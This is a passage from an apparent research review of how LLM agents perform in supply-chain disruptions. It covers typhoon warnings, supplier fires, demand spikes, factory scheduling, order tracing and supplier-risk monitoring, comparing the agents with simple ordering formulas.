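| GPT-6.1 Terra | +4% | 12.5 | +17.0 | 83% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | +16% | 25.7 | +26.3 | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +44% | 46.8 | +61.9 | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +77% | 33.1 | +169.4 | 44% |

The Opus and Sonnet chains were expensive in normal weather mainly because they held a lot of stock, which already protected them from the storm. Without a warning, a closure added only about 15 to their costs, compared with 55.1 for the rule on the same paths. They had little to gain from preparing, but they did so anyway. Even counting the closure, the rule's chain was far cheaper than either of them.

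Terra's total was close to that of the full buffer, but it was spread differently along the chain. Its importer ordered 4.0 extra units, half as many as the rule's importer ordered with the full buffer, and its retailer and wholesaler ordered almost none. Its factory ordered 6.8 extra, more than the importer had asked for. In the other three chains, the retailer and wholesaler also stocked up, by 3.2 to 9.9 units each, although their goods don't come straight through the port, which is the mistake the benchmark warns against. The prompt didn't reward a retailer for protecting itself at the expense of the chain.

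All four models reacted to the update in the right direction, on average ordering more after a 70% update than after a 30% one. But by then they had already placed most of their extra orders and couldn't cancel them. The Opus chain had ordered 37.3 extra units under the 50% warning, about three times as many as the rule with the full buffer. When the risk then fell to 30%, the rule ordered 1.9 units less than normal that day, while the Sonnet chain ordered 5.4 more. In the 12 days after the authority announced that the port would stay open, the LLM chains carried 1.3 to 3.8 times as much surplus stock as the rule.

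Nearly all of Terra and Sol's losses came from false alarms, when the port stayed open and they had paid for stock they didn't need. A company might accept such losses as the price of insurance, but on average the two models only roughly broke even when the port did close. Opus and Sonnet's losses are more worrying, because more than half came from storms in which the warning was right.

Only the Opus and Sonnet losses were statistically significant (p = 0.002 for each). Their chains cost more with the warning than without it on all ten demand paths. The Terra chain cost more on five paths and the Sol chain on seven, which could easily be chance (p = 0.56 and 0.19). Joo and colleagues also compared each chain's result with that of the rule with half the buffer. Sol, Opus and Sonnet did significantly worse than the rule, while Terra did not. This is reasonable evidence that Sol used the warning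 less well than a simple formula did, but not that the warning harmed it. The rule's own gain of 7.8 could also be chance on ten paths, but the 1,000-path runs show that it is real.

A spending cap would probably not have prevented these losses. Long and colleagues describe their budget cap as a brake on panic buying, and it works on an agent that suddenly places a huge order after running out of stock. Opus's importer ordered 15.5 extra units over five days, or about 3 a day on top of the usual 4. Customers sometimes buy 8 units in a day, so a cap loose enough for a busy day would allow most of those orders. A person approving the orders might miss them too, because the agent's explanation can sound sensible. On day 11, for example, Sonnet's retailer explained that it was ordering "slightly above the mean demand of 4 to build a small buffer".

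### Too much stock, or stock in the wrong place

The Terra, Sol and Opus chains lost money by holding too much stock. When the port closed after a 70% update, the warning raised Terra's holding costs by 42.2 and cut its backlog costs by 32.1. Sol's holding costs rose by 54.8 and its backlog costs fell by 49.2. In both chains, the extra stock cost slightly more than it saved. Opus paid 78.0 more to hold stock across all four echelons and saved only 10.1 in backlog costs, because it was already well stocked.

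Sonnet's chain ran short despite its extra orders. In the same storm, the warning raised its cost by 204.0, of which 127.6 came from backlog at the importer. The wholesaler ordered more from the importer before and during the closure, which drained the importer's stock when it could not restock. The importer's backlog tripled, from 63.7 to 191.3 unit-days, and most of it built up after the port reopened.

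Sonnet's agents also ordered at the wrong time. From day 16 to day 19, the other three chains ordered 5 to 12 fewer units than in the same closure without a warning, because they had already stocked up, while the Sonnet chain ordered 30.8 more. The importer's share of those orders could arrive only after the port reopened, and then had to queue behind the cargo already waiting.

The amount of extra stock explains Opus's loss but not Sonnet's. Joo and colleagues calculated what the order-up-to rule would lose if it ordered as much extra as each model did, with the extra stock held either at the importer or at every echelon. With Opus's amount, the rule would lose 42.1 to 72.6, and Opus lost 61.9. With Sonnet's amount, the rule would lose 23.0 to 36.7, but Sonnet lost 169.4.

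Joo and colleagues link Sonnet's loss to its neglect of the supply line. They estimated this by fitting a formula to the orders, much as Sterman did with his players, and comparing how strongly each agent reacted to goods on the way and to goods in stock. Sonnet counted far less of its supply line than the other three models did, only 27% at the importer and 13% at the wholesaler. At the retailer and factory, it ordered more when more goods were already on the way.

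That is consistent with a drained importer, but the percentages for Sonnet are shaky because they are ratios and Sonnet barely reacted to its stock either. When it was short by 10 units, it raised its daily order by less than one unit, while Sterman's players raised theirs by 2.6. Its importer reacted much more strongly to the closure itself, ordering 2.2 more units a day while the port was shut. It may therefore be more accurate to say that Sonnet ordered in response to the news and paid little attention to any of its stock figures. Four models with one outlier are too few to separate these explanations. Joo and colleagues suggest testing this by printing the sum of stock and supply line, minus backlog, in the prompt. If the loss shrinks, the arithmetic was the cause, and a company could fix it cheaply.

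### How far the typhoon results reach

The warnings stated the probability of a closure as a number, and the notices gave its expected length. A formula could use these numbers as easily as an agent could, and the benchmark did. The experiment therefore tests whether agents can turn a known risk into a sensible order quantity. The main argument for using agents is that they can get useful information from a vague bulletin that no formula could process, which the experiment doesn't test. The result does suggest that a company could have a model read the bulletin and estimate the risk, then have ordinary software calculate the order, but the study didn't include that arrangement.

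The models also ran at low reasoning effort, with Opus averaging 146 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per reply and Terra 51. That is little for a decision that involves lead times, a probability and three other companies, and more reasoning might well remove some of the errors. The experiments also used only one wording of the prompt. In the beer game without disruptions, a small change to the stated goal raised one model's cost by 70%. These results therefore don't establish that Sonnet will always do worst or that Terra is safe.

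Ten demand paths are enough to detect a loss as large as Sonnet's, but not small gains or losses. On these paths, a closure also added only 55.1 to the rule's cost, instead of the usual 115.5, which makes the losses from the warning look larger relative to the storm's cost. The Opus chain lost 2.25 times as much from the warning as the storm would cost a well-run chain without a warning, and the Sonnet chain lost 6.15 times as much. Measured against the storm's cost on all 1,000 paths, the ratios fall to 1.07 and 2.93. Each agent also made each decision only once, so the results mix random variation in its answers with the effect of demand.

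The simulated chain sells one product through a single port that no other company uses, and its factory has unlimited capacity. When Sonnet's importer ordered too much, it lengthened a queue made up entirely of its own goods, which is very unlikely at a real port such as Ningbo. Real importers can also often switch ports or pay for air freight. Ocean shipping takes weeks, so a seven-day warning would come too late for most new orders.

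Joo and colleagues found that three of the four models over-ordered compared with a good formula, but no people played under the same warnings, so the study can't show whether a human buyer would have done better. As a stand-in for people, the researchers used Sterman's formula with the average settings of his players. That chain cost 1,284 in normal weather, more than any of the LLM chains. But they programmed the formula's reaction to the warning, so it can't show how a person would react. People might well do worse, since more than a fifth of the players in Sterman and Dogan's experiment placed enormous orders without any reason to hoard.

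### Alerts about drugs and ports

*ShortageSim* (Cui, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) also found that early warnings lead LLM buyers to stock up. It simulated US medicine shortages in quarterly turns, with LLM agents as the manufacturers, a group of hospitals that buys the drug, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which issues the alerts. Under one policy the FDA waited until a shortage was confirmed, and under the other it warned of possible shortages. The early warnings raised average stockpiling from 7.7% to 16.9%, while total supply hardly changed. Manufacturers were unsure about future demand and didn't invest in extra capacity, so the warnings mostly made buyers compete for the same supply.

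This result resembles the typhoon result but is weaker evidence of over-reaction. The buyer's instructions were that stockpiling "should ONLY be used when credible shortage signals appear", with FDA alerts given as an example, so an agent that bought more after an alert was following them. The buyer also had a stronger financial incentive to stockpile, because running out of a drug cost 11 times as much per unit as holding it in stock, compared with twice as much in the typhoon study. There was no benchmark for the right amount of stock, so more than twice as much may still have been too little for an individual hospital.

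Alerts can be useful when manufacturers are able to add capacity, as in the drug simulation. Simulated shortages lasted 19.1% longer than the real ones they were based on when the FDA made no announcements, compared with 4.5% longer when it could issue alerts. Confirmed alerts gave some manufacturers a reason to expand. In the typhoon chain, nobody could add capacity at the port, which was the bottleneck, so the only possible response to a warning was to move stock around.

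In another test, models tended to react too little. *CyPortQA* (Kuai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) covers 2,917 situations in which a storm threatened a US port, drawn from 145 ports and 90 storms. Seven models were given the official forecast maps, tables and bulletins and asked separate questions about each situation, including which of the Coast Guard's four alert levels, from Whiskey up to Zulu, the port should be on. GPT-4o did best, with 35% of its answers right, 37% too low and 27% too high. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite chose too low a level 58% of the time, and Llama 3.2 61%.

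Joo and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in the task. A model that rates a storm gives one answer, while an ordering agent makes a new decision every day and can add a few more units each day under a warning. This is partly right. The order-up-to rule raises its target once, and the next day it counts the extra units as already ordered. An agent can add a little extra again the next morning, and four agents in a row can each do this for five days. But that is largely the old failure to count the supply line, and daily ordering doesn't make it inevitable. Terra's agents ordered every day under the same warnings, and its importer ordered fewer extra units than the rule with the full buffer.

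The two experiments also differ in too many other ways to settle the question. The port benchmark used much older models, which had to interpret maps and know the Coast Guard's procedures, whereas the ordering agents were given a percentage. Five of the seven models scored below the 25% expected from random guessing among four levels, so their answers may be weak evidence of how cautious they are. Zulu is the highest level, so when it is correct, every wrong answer is too low. Another model graded answers to a related question about how the port should prepare, and Kuai and colleagues describe many of the answers as vague advice such as "monitor conditions". Such advice counts as under-reacting, but it looks more like ignorance of port rules than a low estimate of the danger.

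A fairer test would use the same models and the same typhoon warning for both tasks. One group of agents would choose a single extra quantity on day 11, and another would order daily as before. If the daily orders added up to much more than the single quantity, repeated ordering would be the cause of the excess, and a company could have its agent decide once how much extra stock to hold for a storm instead of reconsidering it every morning.

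## Experiments with sudden stoppages and demand spikes

Fires and machine failures usually come without warning, so an agent can react only after supply has stopped. *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) tested this situation in a supply chain adapted from a classroom factory game.

### A fire at the supplier

Four agents each run one company: a retailer, a distributor, a factory or the factory's supplier. Customers buy about 12 units a period, and an order normally takes three periods to arrive. A company that runs out of stock loses the sale, whereas in the beer game it would still owe the goods. Software blocks any order that is larger than a 60-unit truckload or costs more than the company's cash. In period 5 of 12, a fire destroys the supplier's stock and stops its production for three periods.

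Amar tested three small models at low reasoning effort, each in three games with the fire and three without. Two scripted rules played the same games. The pass-through rule orders exactly what the company's customer just ordered, and the other is an order-up-to rule that updates its demand forecast every period. The table shows the variance of a company's orders divided by the variance of customer demand, so 1 means no amplification.

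| Orders set by | Retailer, no fire | Retailer, fire | Supplier, no fire | Supplier, fire |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass-through rule | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Order-up-to rule | 5.8 | 7.1 | 40.9 | 119.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5 | 24.7 | 130.4 | 178.9 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7.0 | 8.0 | 52.4 | 110.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 12.7 | 12.1 | 13.1 | 85.4 |

All three models amplified demand, and DeepSeek amplified it more than the order-up-to rule did at every company. But the fire didn't clearly hurt the models more than it hurt the rule. The supplier's ratio rose by 48 to 72 in the LLM chains and by 79 under the rule. Some of that rise is automatic, because the fire puts three zeros into the supplier's production record.

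The pass-through rule did best because copying the last order is close to ideal when demand is steady, as it is in this game. The order-up-to rule amplified demand because it kept revising its forecast.

DeepSeek and Luna ordered in bursts, with no order in 39% to 60% of their decisions, although the game has no fixed cost per order to justify batching. One typical Luna retailer ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0 units. The average of 10.5 a period is reasonable for a shop that starts with some stock, but a distributor can't easily plan around such uneven orders. The agents often explained that stock and incoming shipments would cover demand, so they seem to have ordered badly even though they counted those shipments.

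Every model filled at least 94% of customer orders in every game, with or without the fire. This is weak evidence that the agents handled the fire well, because the pass-through rule made no adjustment for it and still filled 100%. The three companies below the supplier start with 72 units between them, about six periods of sales, and production stopped for only three periods, so a longer stoppage would be a better test. The agents' chains usually made less money than the scripted ones, and the only exception was GLM in the games without a fire.

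Rule-breaking was rare. The software blocked 9 of the models' 864 decisions, 8 of which were orders the company couldn't pay for. Amar's keyword search detected no proposals for forbidden side payments. The agents were told in the prompt that the game recorded violations, so the result may not carry over to rules that nobody checks.

### How many runs a test needs

Amar reran the DeepSeek and Luna games with the same prompts, settings and customer demand. No model call failed in Luna's fire games in either round, so only randomness in the model's answers could change the outcome. Between rounds, the supplier's ratio rose from 8.0 to 134.2 in one game and fell from 94.2 to 28.0 in another. This is the agent bullwhip that Long and colleagues measured in normal trading, and it is large enough to reverse a conclusion. In the second round, the fire appeared to multiply the swings in the factory's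 orders by about six, from 17.1 to 99.4. In the first round, it appeared to have no effect, with the swings going from 63.6 to 59.5, although some of the first-round games without a fire included failed calls.

Luna's six fire games allow a rough estimate of how many would be enough. The factory's ratio averaged 79 with a standard deviation of about 45. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs about

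$$n \approx \frac{16\,s^2}{\Delta^2}$$

games in each condition, where $s$ is the standard deviation between games and $\Delta$ is the difference to detect. To detect a difference of 40, half the average, a researcher would need about 20 games with the fire and 20 without. A difference of 20 would take about 80 of each. Six games are too few to pin down the standard deviation, and games without a fire may vary less, so these numbers are only a guide. They do suggest that the 30 runs per set-up in Long and colleagues' study are in the right range and that three are far too few.

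In both rounds, however, DeepSeek and Luna amplified demand more than the pass-through rule at every company, and DeepSeek also amplified it more than the order-up-to rule. Amar ran GLM only once.

### When a model doesn't answer

In the first round, 22 of DeepSeek's 288 calls and 8 of Luna's failed. The simulation treated each failure as an order of zero and logged it as a broken rule. Luna had hit a limit on requests per minute, and slowing the calls fixed this. DeepSeek's answers had exceeded the length limit. With the limit tripled to 12,000 tokens, seven calls still failed because the model used all its tokens on hidden reasoning and never gave an order.

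In a live system, the same default would make a shop silently skip an order. Suppose a shop sells 12 units a period, misses one order and then catches up. Its supplier receives orders for 12, 0 and 24 units instead of 12 each time, and might cut production just before the double order arrives. The shop runs short three periods after the failure unless its safety stock covers the gap. If several companies in the chain use the same model provider, an outage could stop all their orders at once.

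A company can avoid most of this cheaply by having ordinary software place an order calculated by a formula and alert a person whenever the model doesn't reply. It should also log missing replies separately, as Amar now does, because an agent that replies with an order of zero needs a different fix from one that doesn't reply.

### The collaboration paradox

A much more alarming result comes from Dhar (2026), in *The Collaboration Paradox*, which reports that AI agents designed to cooperate served customers worse than a simple rule without AI. The simulation has a supplier, a manufacturer and a retailer, runs for 150 days, and has average demand of 10 units a day. On day 60, one of four things goes wrong:

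- The supplier's production time doubles for 20 days.
- Shipments to the manufacturer take longer for 15 days.
- Customer demand rises by 50% for 20 days.
- The manufacturer loses 70% of its stock.

In the baseline, all three companies use an order-up-to rule with fixed targets. In the second design, the manufacturer uses a "selfish" agent that looks up responses in a document collection and acts only on local information. In the collaborative design, the manufacturer orders for the whole chain and is supposed to keep the retailer stocked, an arrangement called vendor-managed inventory.

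The baseline met about 11% of demand. The selfish agent did no better, except after the loss of stock, when a large emergency order raised the share met from 11.65% to 16.97% and cut costs from $13,763 to $9,921. The collaborative versions often met less than 5% of demand.

According to the paper's introduction, the collapse was not caused by an implementation error, but the results section describes one. The manufacturer stored everything it received, the retailer had stopped placing orders, and the program had no step that sent goods from one to the other. Later versions had bugs in how they counted stock. Any decision-maker would have left the retailer without goods under those conditions, so the "hoarding" is not evidence about how LLM agents behave.

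The baseline's 11% service level is no more informative, because it must come from the set-up rather than from the disruptions. Even if customers had received nothing for 20 days and everything on the other 130, service would have been 87%.

Dhar's final design reached 100% service during a transport delay. It added the missing deliveries and also let the AI component choose new stock targets, so we can't tell from this result how much the AI contributed. The documents the AI component searched already contained the targets and the three possible responses to the delay. In this last experiment, a fixed program, not a live model, turned the retrieved text into a strategy. Dhar lists a comparison with a rule-based strategy generator as future work.

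No later study appears to have repeated the experiment. The closest evidence suggests the opposite, since Jiang and colleagues found that order swings shrank in every group of LLM agents that shared information. Dhar's work offers an old but practical lesson about software: a company that takes ordering away from its shops has to make sure that something else sends them goods.

### Demand spikes

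The best evidence on demand spikes comes from *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which tested Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 Mini on 1,320 ordering problems. Each problem has one buyer and one product and lasts about 50 periods. The study compared an ordering formula alone, an LLM alone, an LLM that sees the formula's order and can override it, and an LLM that estimates demand and delivery times for the formula to use. The score is profit as a share of what the buyer would earn by meeting all demand with no leftover stock.

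In one family of problems, demand jumps or drops for ten periods and then returns fully or partly to normal. The formula is badly suited to this because it weights all past demand equally. If sales rise from 100 to 200 in period 16, its forecast at the start of period 20 is still only about 117. These are the scores for Gemini 3 Flash:

| Who decides | Spike or dip, immediate delivery | Spike or dip, four-period lead time | All products, a quarter of orders lost |
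| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formula | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| LLM alone | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| LLM may override the formula | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| LLM estimates, formula orders | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.22 |

With immediate delivery, all three models working alone scored 0.83 or 0.84 on these problems, matching the formula. With a four-period lead time, they scored between 0.24 and 0.42, while the formula scored 0.47. So the models have more trouble accounting for goods in transit than reacting to a spike. *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (2026) also reports a performance gap that widens with lead time, and attributes it to the difficulty of managing stock in transit.

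Models also mistake random variation for lasting changes in demand. In a problem where demand always averaged 100, Gemini took one period with sales of 145 as a lasting change and forecast 145 to 150 for the next period. Sales then came in at 115, 89, 102, 73 and 63.

Explaining a surge to suppliers might help them tell whether it will last. Chopra, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Ripple Effect Protocol*, ran a beer game in which demand doubled in round 4. In one version, the agents sent each other their orders with free-text reasons. In the other, they also described how their orders would change with conditions, such as ordering 15 more units if demand rose by 10%, and the system combined these statements into shared stock targets. The second version cut the chain's cost from $7,300 to $4,251 and settled in three or four rounds instead of more than ten.

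That is a big improvement, but the experiment used Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, ran three to five trials per set-up, and included no ordering formula for comparison. The shared targets alone may have produced the improvement, since they resemble the target in an order-up-to rule.

### Orders that never arrive

Agents did clearly better than the formula when orders went missing. In a third of Baek and colleagues' problems, each order arrived after one, two or three periods or never arrived, with equal probability. The formula kept counting lost goods as stock in transit, so for one clothing item it counted 936 units in transit and recommended ordering nothing. Gemini inferred from the dates that several shipments were lost, lowered the in-transit figure to 390 and ordered 210 units.

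This is the opposite of undercounting the supply line and can be just as costly. In a real disruption, a supplier may stop communicating without canceling any orders, so an agent that can tell which goods are still coming would be valuable.

The comparison favors the agents, though, because their prompt warned them that orders could disappear and that the formula couldn't detect it. A programmer could fix the formula by writing off any order more than three periods old, but Baek and colleagues didn't test that version. Performance also varied by model. On products that had both a spike or dip and lost orders, Gemini and Grok working alone averaged 0.35, GPT-5 Mini 0.18 and the formula 0.10.

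People caught some of the lost orders that the model missed. Baek and colleagues had 69 participants play three of the problems, one of which included lost orders. Participants who saw the AI's recommendation and reasoning before placing each order scored 0.534, compared with 0.482 for the AI alone. When the AI placed the orders and people could only advise it every four periods, the score was 0.464. Reviewing every order was worth the effort in a short game, but a buyer with thousands of products could hardly do this.

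### Breakdowns and bottlenecks

In factory scheduling, when a machine fails, the agent has to choose which job goes next and on which machine. *DynaSchedBench* (Cao, Yuan and Liu, 2026) tested ten models on 70 simulated factories with random breakdowns, late changes to due dates and periods when one group of machines becomes a bottleneck. It measured how much longer each schedule took than the best one found for that factory.

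The models' schedules took on average 1.0% to 1.9% longer than the best schedules. Of 24 fixed rules, the best took 1.1% longer, the median 1.9% and the worst 52%. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, was statistically tied with the best rule. An LLM is therefore a safe choice for a factory that doesn't know which rule suits it, but offers little if the factory already knows. The software offered the agents only valid moves, which rules out the worst mistakes. The averages combine calm factories with heavily disrupted ones, so they don't isolate the models' response to a breakdown.

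Cao and colleagues also report an "observability paradox", in which agents did worse with full information about the factory's structure (schedules 1.66% longer than the best) than with a short statistical summary (0.65%). The standard error of the first figure is about one percentage point, as large as the difference. The medians are close (0.35% and 0.25%), so a few bad schedules could easily account for the result.

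Luo (2026) reaches a harsher conclusion in *From Topology to Trajectory*, which simulates export bans and material shortages in the semiconductor industry. Luo reports that ordinary LLM planners often suffer from "decision paralysis", and that a system with a built-in supply chain simulator earned rewards 250% higher than the strongest of these planners. A follow-up, *ReflectiChain* (2026), acknowledges that the data are synthetic and that an LLM still does part of the scoring. These limitations make the size of the gain hard to trust. Failed calls can also look like paralysis, as they did in Amar's first round, so a convincing test would have to count them separately.

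### Vehicles that must change route

The evidence on rerouting is thin. *Thinking While Driving* (2025) simulated vehicles whose LLM agents could change route as traffic built up. These vehicles spread out better and caused less congestion than vehicles using A*, a standard route-finding algorithm. But the A* vehicles kept to fixed routes while the LLM agents received live traffic data, so any navigation program with the same data might have done as well.

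*Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (2026) tested ways to revise travel itineraries after bookings fell through. When several things went wrong at once, rebuilding the whole trip with Gemini and Z3, a program that searches for a plan satisfying every constraint, succeeded most often. For a single disruption, a conventional planner that repaired only the broken part did about as well and kept more of the original plan. That difference would matter to freight companies because every changed booking can bring a fee or a missed connection. Disruptions to truck and container transport remain largely untested. The benchmarks listed in *Vehicle Routing Problem Meets Large Language Models* (2026) mostly test whether a model can design or write a routing program rather than whether it can run a fleet during a disruption.

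### Agents that call a solver

An optimization solver is software that finds the best plan for given numbers and constraints. When an agent uses one, the LLM describes the problem and the solver picks the quantities, which avoids arithmetic mistakes and can improve results. In *LLM-Based Exogenous World Modeling for Dynamic Scheduling*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had an LLM forecast which jobs would arrive next and left the scheduling to a planning program. Compared with the best of eight standard rules, weighted lateness fell by 6% to 21% in one type of factory and by 22% to 46% in a more flexible type. Cao and colleagues' agents, which chose every job themselves, only matched good rules. The two studies used different factories, so the comparison is at best weak evidence that leaving the scheduling to a program helps.

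The remaining risk is that the LLM describes the problem wrongly. *DScheLLM* (2026) reports that a specially trained model turned every combination of machine outages and other events into input that a solver could use, but a solver will also accept an outage entered for the wrong machine.

*OptiRepair* (2026), which has agents fix supply-chain models that have no solution, gives an example reply in which an agent raises the capacity at one stage from 20 to 50 because demand is 45. This repairs the model if the 20 was a typing error, but if a fire had cut the capacity to 20, the solver would plan for goods that nobody can make. A company can prevent this by letting the agent change orders and routes but not physical limits, which should come from the factory's records.

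An agent used this way can help in a stoppage even if it never chooses a quantity. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (2025) describes a planner who asks in plain language for a new plan that avoids a disrupted factory, and gets back the plan, its cost and the demand it would leave unmet. The existing planning software calculates the plan. The paper also warns that, as of mid-2025, LLMs could not yet build reliable models of complex industrial supply chains from scratch.

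### Which failures recur

Three weaknesses appear in several designs and with different models. Agents that set their own quantities tend to amplify swings up the supply chain, their results vary a lot between identical runs, and they order worse when lead times are long. All three also occur in normal trading, so a company can look for them before a disruption.

Only Amar's study found that agents order in bursts without a cost reason, and only two of its three models did so much more than the formula. The evidence for decision paralysis comes from Luo's simulation, and the evidence that too much information does harm comes from a noisy comparison. There is no real evidence that cooperating agents hoard, because Dhar's program caused the hoarding. The agents' main strength, noticing that an order will never arrive, was also found in a single study, but all three models tested there showed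 it.

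## Narrow tasks inside companies

In experiments so far, agents did worst when they had to choose order quantities repeatedly. Many supply chain jobs don't involve that choice, such as finding out why a delivery is late, drafting a sales plan for a person to check, scanning the news for trouble at a distant supplier, or settling the terms of a small contract. In tests, agents do some of these jobs well, especially when they have a written procedure or a reliable tool. Their performance in real companies is harder to judge because most published results come from the companies themselves.

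### Tracing an order

Guan, Liu and Cao (2026), in *SupChain-Bench*, tested whether models can find out what happened to a customer's order. Guan works at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, and the test uses a simulated database like those of online shops. One purchase can involve several shipments, and each shipment can involve several warehouse jobs. Experienced staff supplied the standard operating procedure, which has five steps:

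1. Find all the shipments and warehouse jobs that belong to the order.
2. Check the status of each shipment.
3. If someone canceled a shipment, find out who did it and why.
4. If a shipment shows an error, look up the reason.
5. Check every warehouse job for its status and any errors.

One example order has five shipments, three of them canceled, and 11 warehouse jobs. Steps 3 and 5 take two lookups per item, so the full procedure takes 1 + 5 + 6 + 22 = 34 lookups. The model in the example made eight, got an error message because it had misnamed an input, and stopped. Nothing in its answer showed that anything was missing. The agents could only read records, so the worst outcome was a wrong answer.

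The table shows how often agents retrieved the right information. The last column is for SupChain-ReAct, the researchers' own framework. Its agent gets no written procedure, works through each question five times and gives the most common answer.

| Model | No procedure | Written procedure | SupChain-ReAct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.9% | 86.7% | – |
| GPT-5 | 35.7% | 84.7% | – |
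| GPT-5 nano | 25.5% | 84.7% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.6% | 39.8% | 75.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.5% | 34.7% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.2% | 37.6% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-Max | 7.1% | 28.6% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.2% | 16.3% | 19.4% |

With the procedure, GPT-5's score on the hardest questions, which take more than 25 steps, rose from 14% to 89%. Most other models gained much less because they often stopped partway through. A model's price did not predict how well it performed. The paper's runs cost $0.62 in total with GPT-5 nano and $153 with Claude Opus 4. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well follow long procedures better.

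The scores without a procedure probably make the models look worse than they are. Guan and colleagues compared what each agent retrieved with what a script following the procedure retrieved. An agent without the procedure can't know that it should check every warehouse job, and some questions don't obviously require it. One question is what the mixed statuses in an order imply about how the system tracks progress, which a sensible person could answer after a few lookups.

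The script also suggests a better design. A company that always wants the full set of records could have ordinary software fetch them and use the LLM only to understand the question and explain the answer. The benchmark doesn't test this design.

Nearly two-thirds of the errors the researchers classified were missing warehouse statuses. In some of these, the agent gave the status but under the wrong field name. In another 15% of the errors, the agent misused the tools or their results. In one case, the database returned "in transit" for a warehouse job and the agent told the user that the job was canceled. An error like this is worse than a missing field because the user has no way of noticing it.

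SupChain-ReAct roughly doubled the scores that the Claude and Gemini models in the table had achieved with the written procedure. The paper says the framework gives the strongest performance, but the researchers didn't test it on the GPT-5 models, which scored higher with the written procedure alone. The framework has the agent reason between lookups and also takes a majority vote, so it is unclear which change helped. Majority voting failed in the beer game, where several order quantities can seem almost equally good. It has a better chance here because each question has one right set of records.

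### Drafting plans at JD.com and Microsoft

JD.com, one of China's largest online retailers, uses LLM agents to help its planners. *Leveraging LLM-Based Agents for Intelligent Supply Chain Planning* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system handles a request for a department's November sales plan. It finds the department's written procedure, breaks the job into tasks, writes database queries, analyzes past sales and drafts the plan. During the month, another agent compares actual sales with the plan and recommends changes.

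The paper reports that planners spent about 40% less time each week processing and analyzing data. The share of plans that were off by less than 5% rose by 22%, and the stock fulfillment rate, which measures how often goods are available, rose by 2–3%. Five of the eight authors work for JD.com, and the paper compares these results only with the company's earlier performance.

The time saving is the easiest to believe, because the agents take over work that planners used to do by hand. The accuracy figure is harder to interpret. If half of the plans were accurate before, a rise of 22% could mean that 61% or 72% would now be accurate. The system also recommends changes during the month, and a plan revised in the third week will end up closer to actual sales. Qi and colleagues don't say whether they scored the original plans or the revised ones.

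In the paper's example, the agent recommends raising the promotion budget by 150% to increase sales by 15%. The plan omits the promotion's cost and whether the extra sales would pay for it. A planner should catch this omission, which is a good reason to keep the agent's role advisory.

Microsoft's system also uses an LLM. Menache, Pathuri and colleagues (2025) report in *How Generative AI Improves Supply Chain Management* that the system cut the time for decisions about data-center hardware from days to minutes. Menache and Pathuri both work at Microsoft. Planners put questions directly to the planning tools, much as in *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions*, which has three of the same authors. Faster decisions would be valuable in a disruption only if they were about as good as the slower ones, and the time saved doesn't measure their quality.

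### Watching distant suppliers

A company usually knows its direct suppliers (tier 1) but may know little about their suppliers (tier 2) or the companies in tiers 3 and 4. Agents that read the news could warn it of problems at these more distant suppliers. *Automating Supply Chain Disruption Monitoring via an Agentic AI Approach* (AlMahri, Xu and Brintrup, 2026) describes such a system, made of seven agents running on GPT-4o. The first reads an article and extracts the countries, industries and companies involved. Others search a map of supplier relationships, score the risk to each tier-1 supplier, recommend a response and look for alternative suppliers. A person reviews the plan before anyone acts on it.

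The researchers tested the system but didn't deploy it. Two experts wrote 30 disruption scenarios for Tesla, Mercedes-Benz and BMW, based on real supplier relationships. In seven of them, the disruption didn't affect the company's suppliers at all. The researchers compared each agent's output with the experts' answers using the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

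Precision is the share of an agent's answers that are correct, and recall is the share of all correct answers that the agent finds. The scores were 0.991 for reading articles, 0.980 for tracing affected suppliers and 0.962 for identifying the riskiest tier-1 suppliers.

The lowest score, 0.899, was for recommending a response, although the experts' answers came from a fixed rule: replace a supplier with a risk score of 0.6 or more, monitor one between 0.45 and 0.59, and leave the rest alone. A few lines of ordinary code would have made no mistakes on this step, except any carried over from earlier steps.

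The agent's explanations were worse than its decisions. Human evaluators rated the accuracy of its account of the affected network at 0.317 out of 1 on average. A manager would read that account when approving the plan, so human approval may protect the company less than it seems to.

If the first agent misreads the article, the search may also wrongly find no affected suppliers, which looks the same as the correct result when a disruption doesn't concern the company. AlMahri and colleagues describe such chains of errors, and the spread of their scores suggests that the risk step usually worked perfectly but failed completely at least once. A simple precaution would be to show the manager which countries, industries and companies the system searched for.

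The system took an average of 3.83 minutes and cost about eight cents per scenario. The paper compares that time with the five days that companies typically need, a figure from a survey for the supply-chain software company Kinaxis. The five days cover the whole response to a disruption, while the agents only produced recommendations from articles that people had already supplied.

The researchers also had the system analyze Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as if it worked for Mercedes-Benz. It found that Johnson Matthey, a direct supplier of catalysts, depended on the Russian mining company Norilsk Nickel, and it suggested Belgium's Umicore as an alternative. This could be very useful to a buyer, but the exercise doesn't test whether the system can give early warning, because the input was an encyclopedia article about the invasion and GPT-4o's training data includes later coverage of the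 effects. There is also a risk that many companies using similar agents would all switch to Umicore in the same week, causing a spike in demand there.

The system can find only suppliers on its map, a fixed snapshot of about 6,500 companies. Such maps are difficult to make. In *Helicase*, Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) wrote 80 test questions about supply chains, some as hard as which Tesla components use lithium from Australian mines. They report that leading LLMs and existing agent frameworks failed the test, while their own specialized system did much better.

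### Negotiating with suppliers

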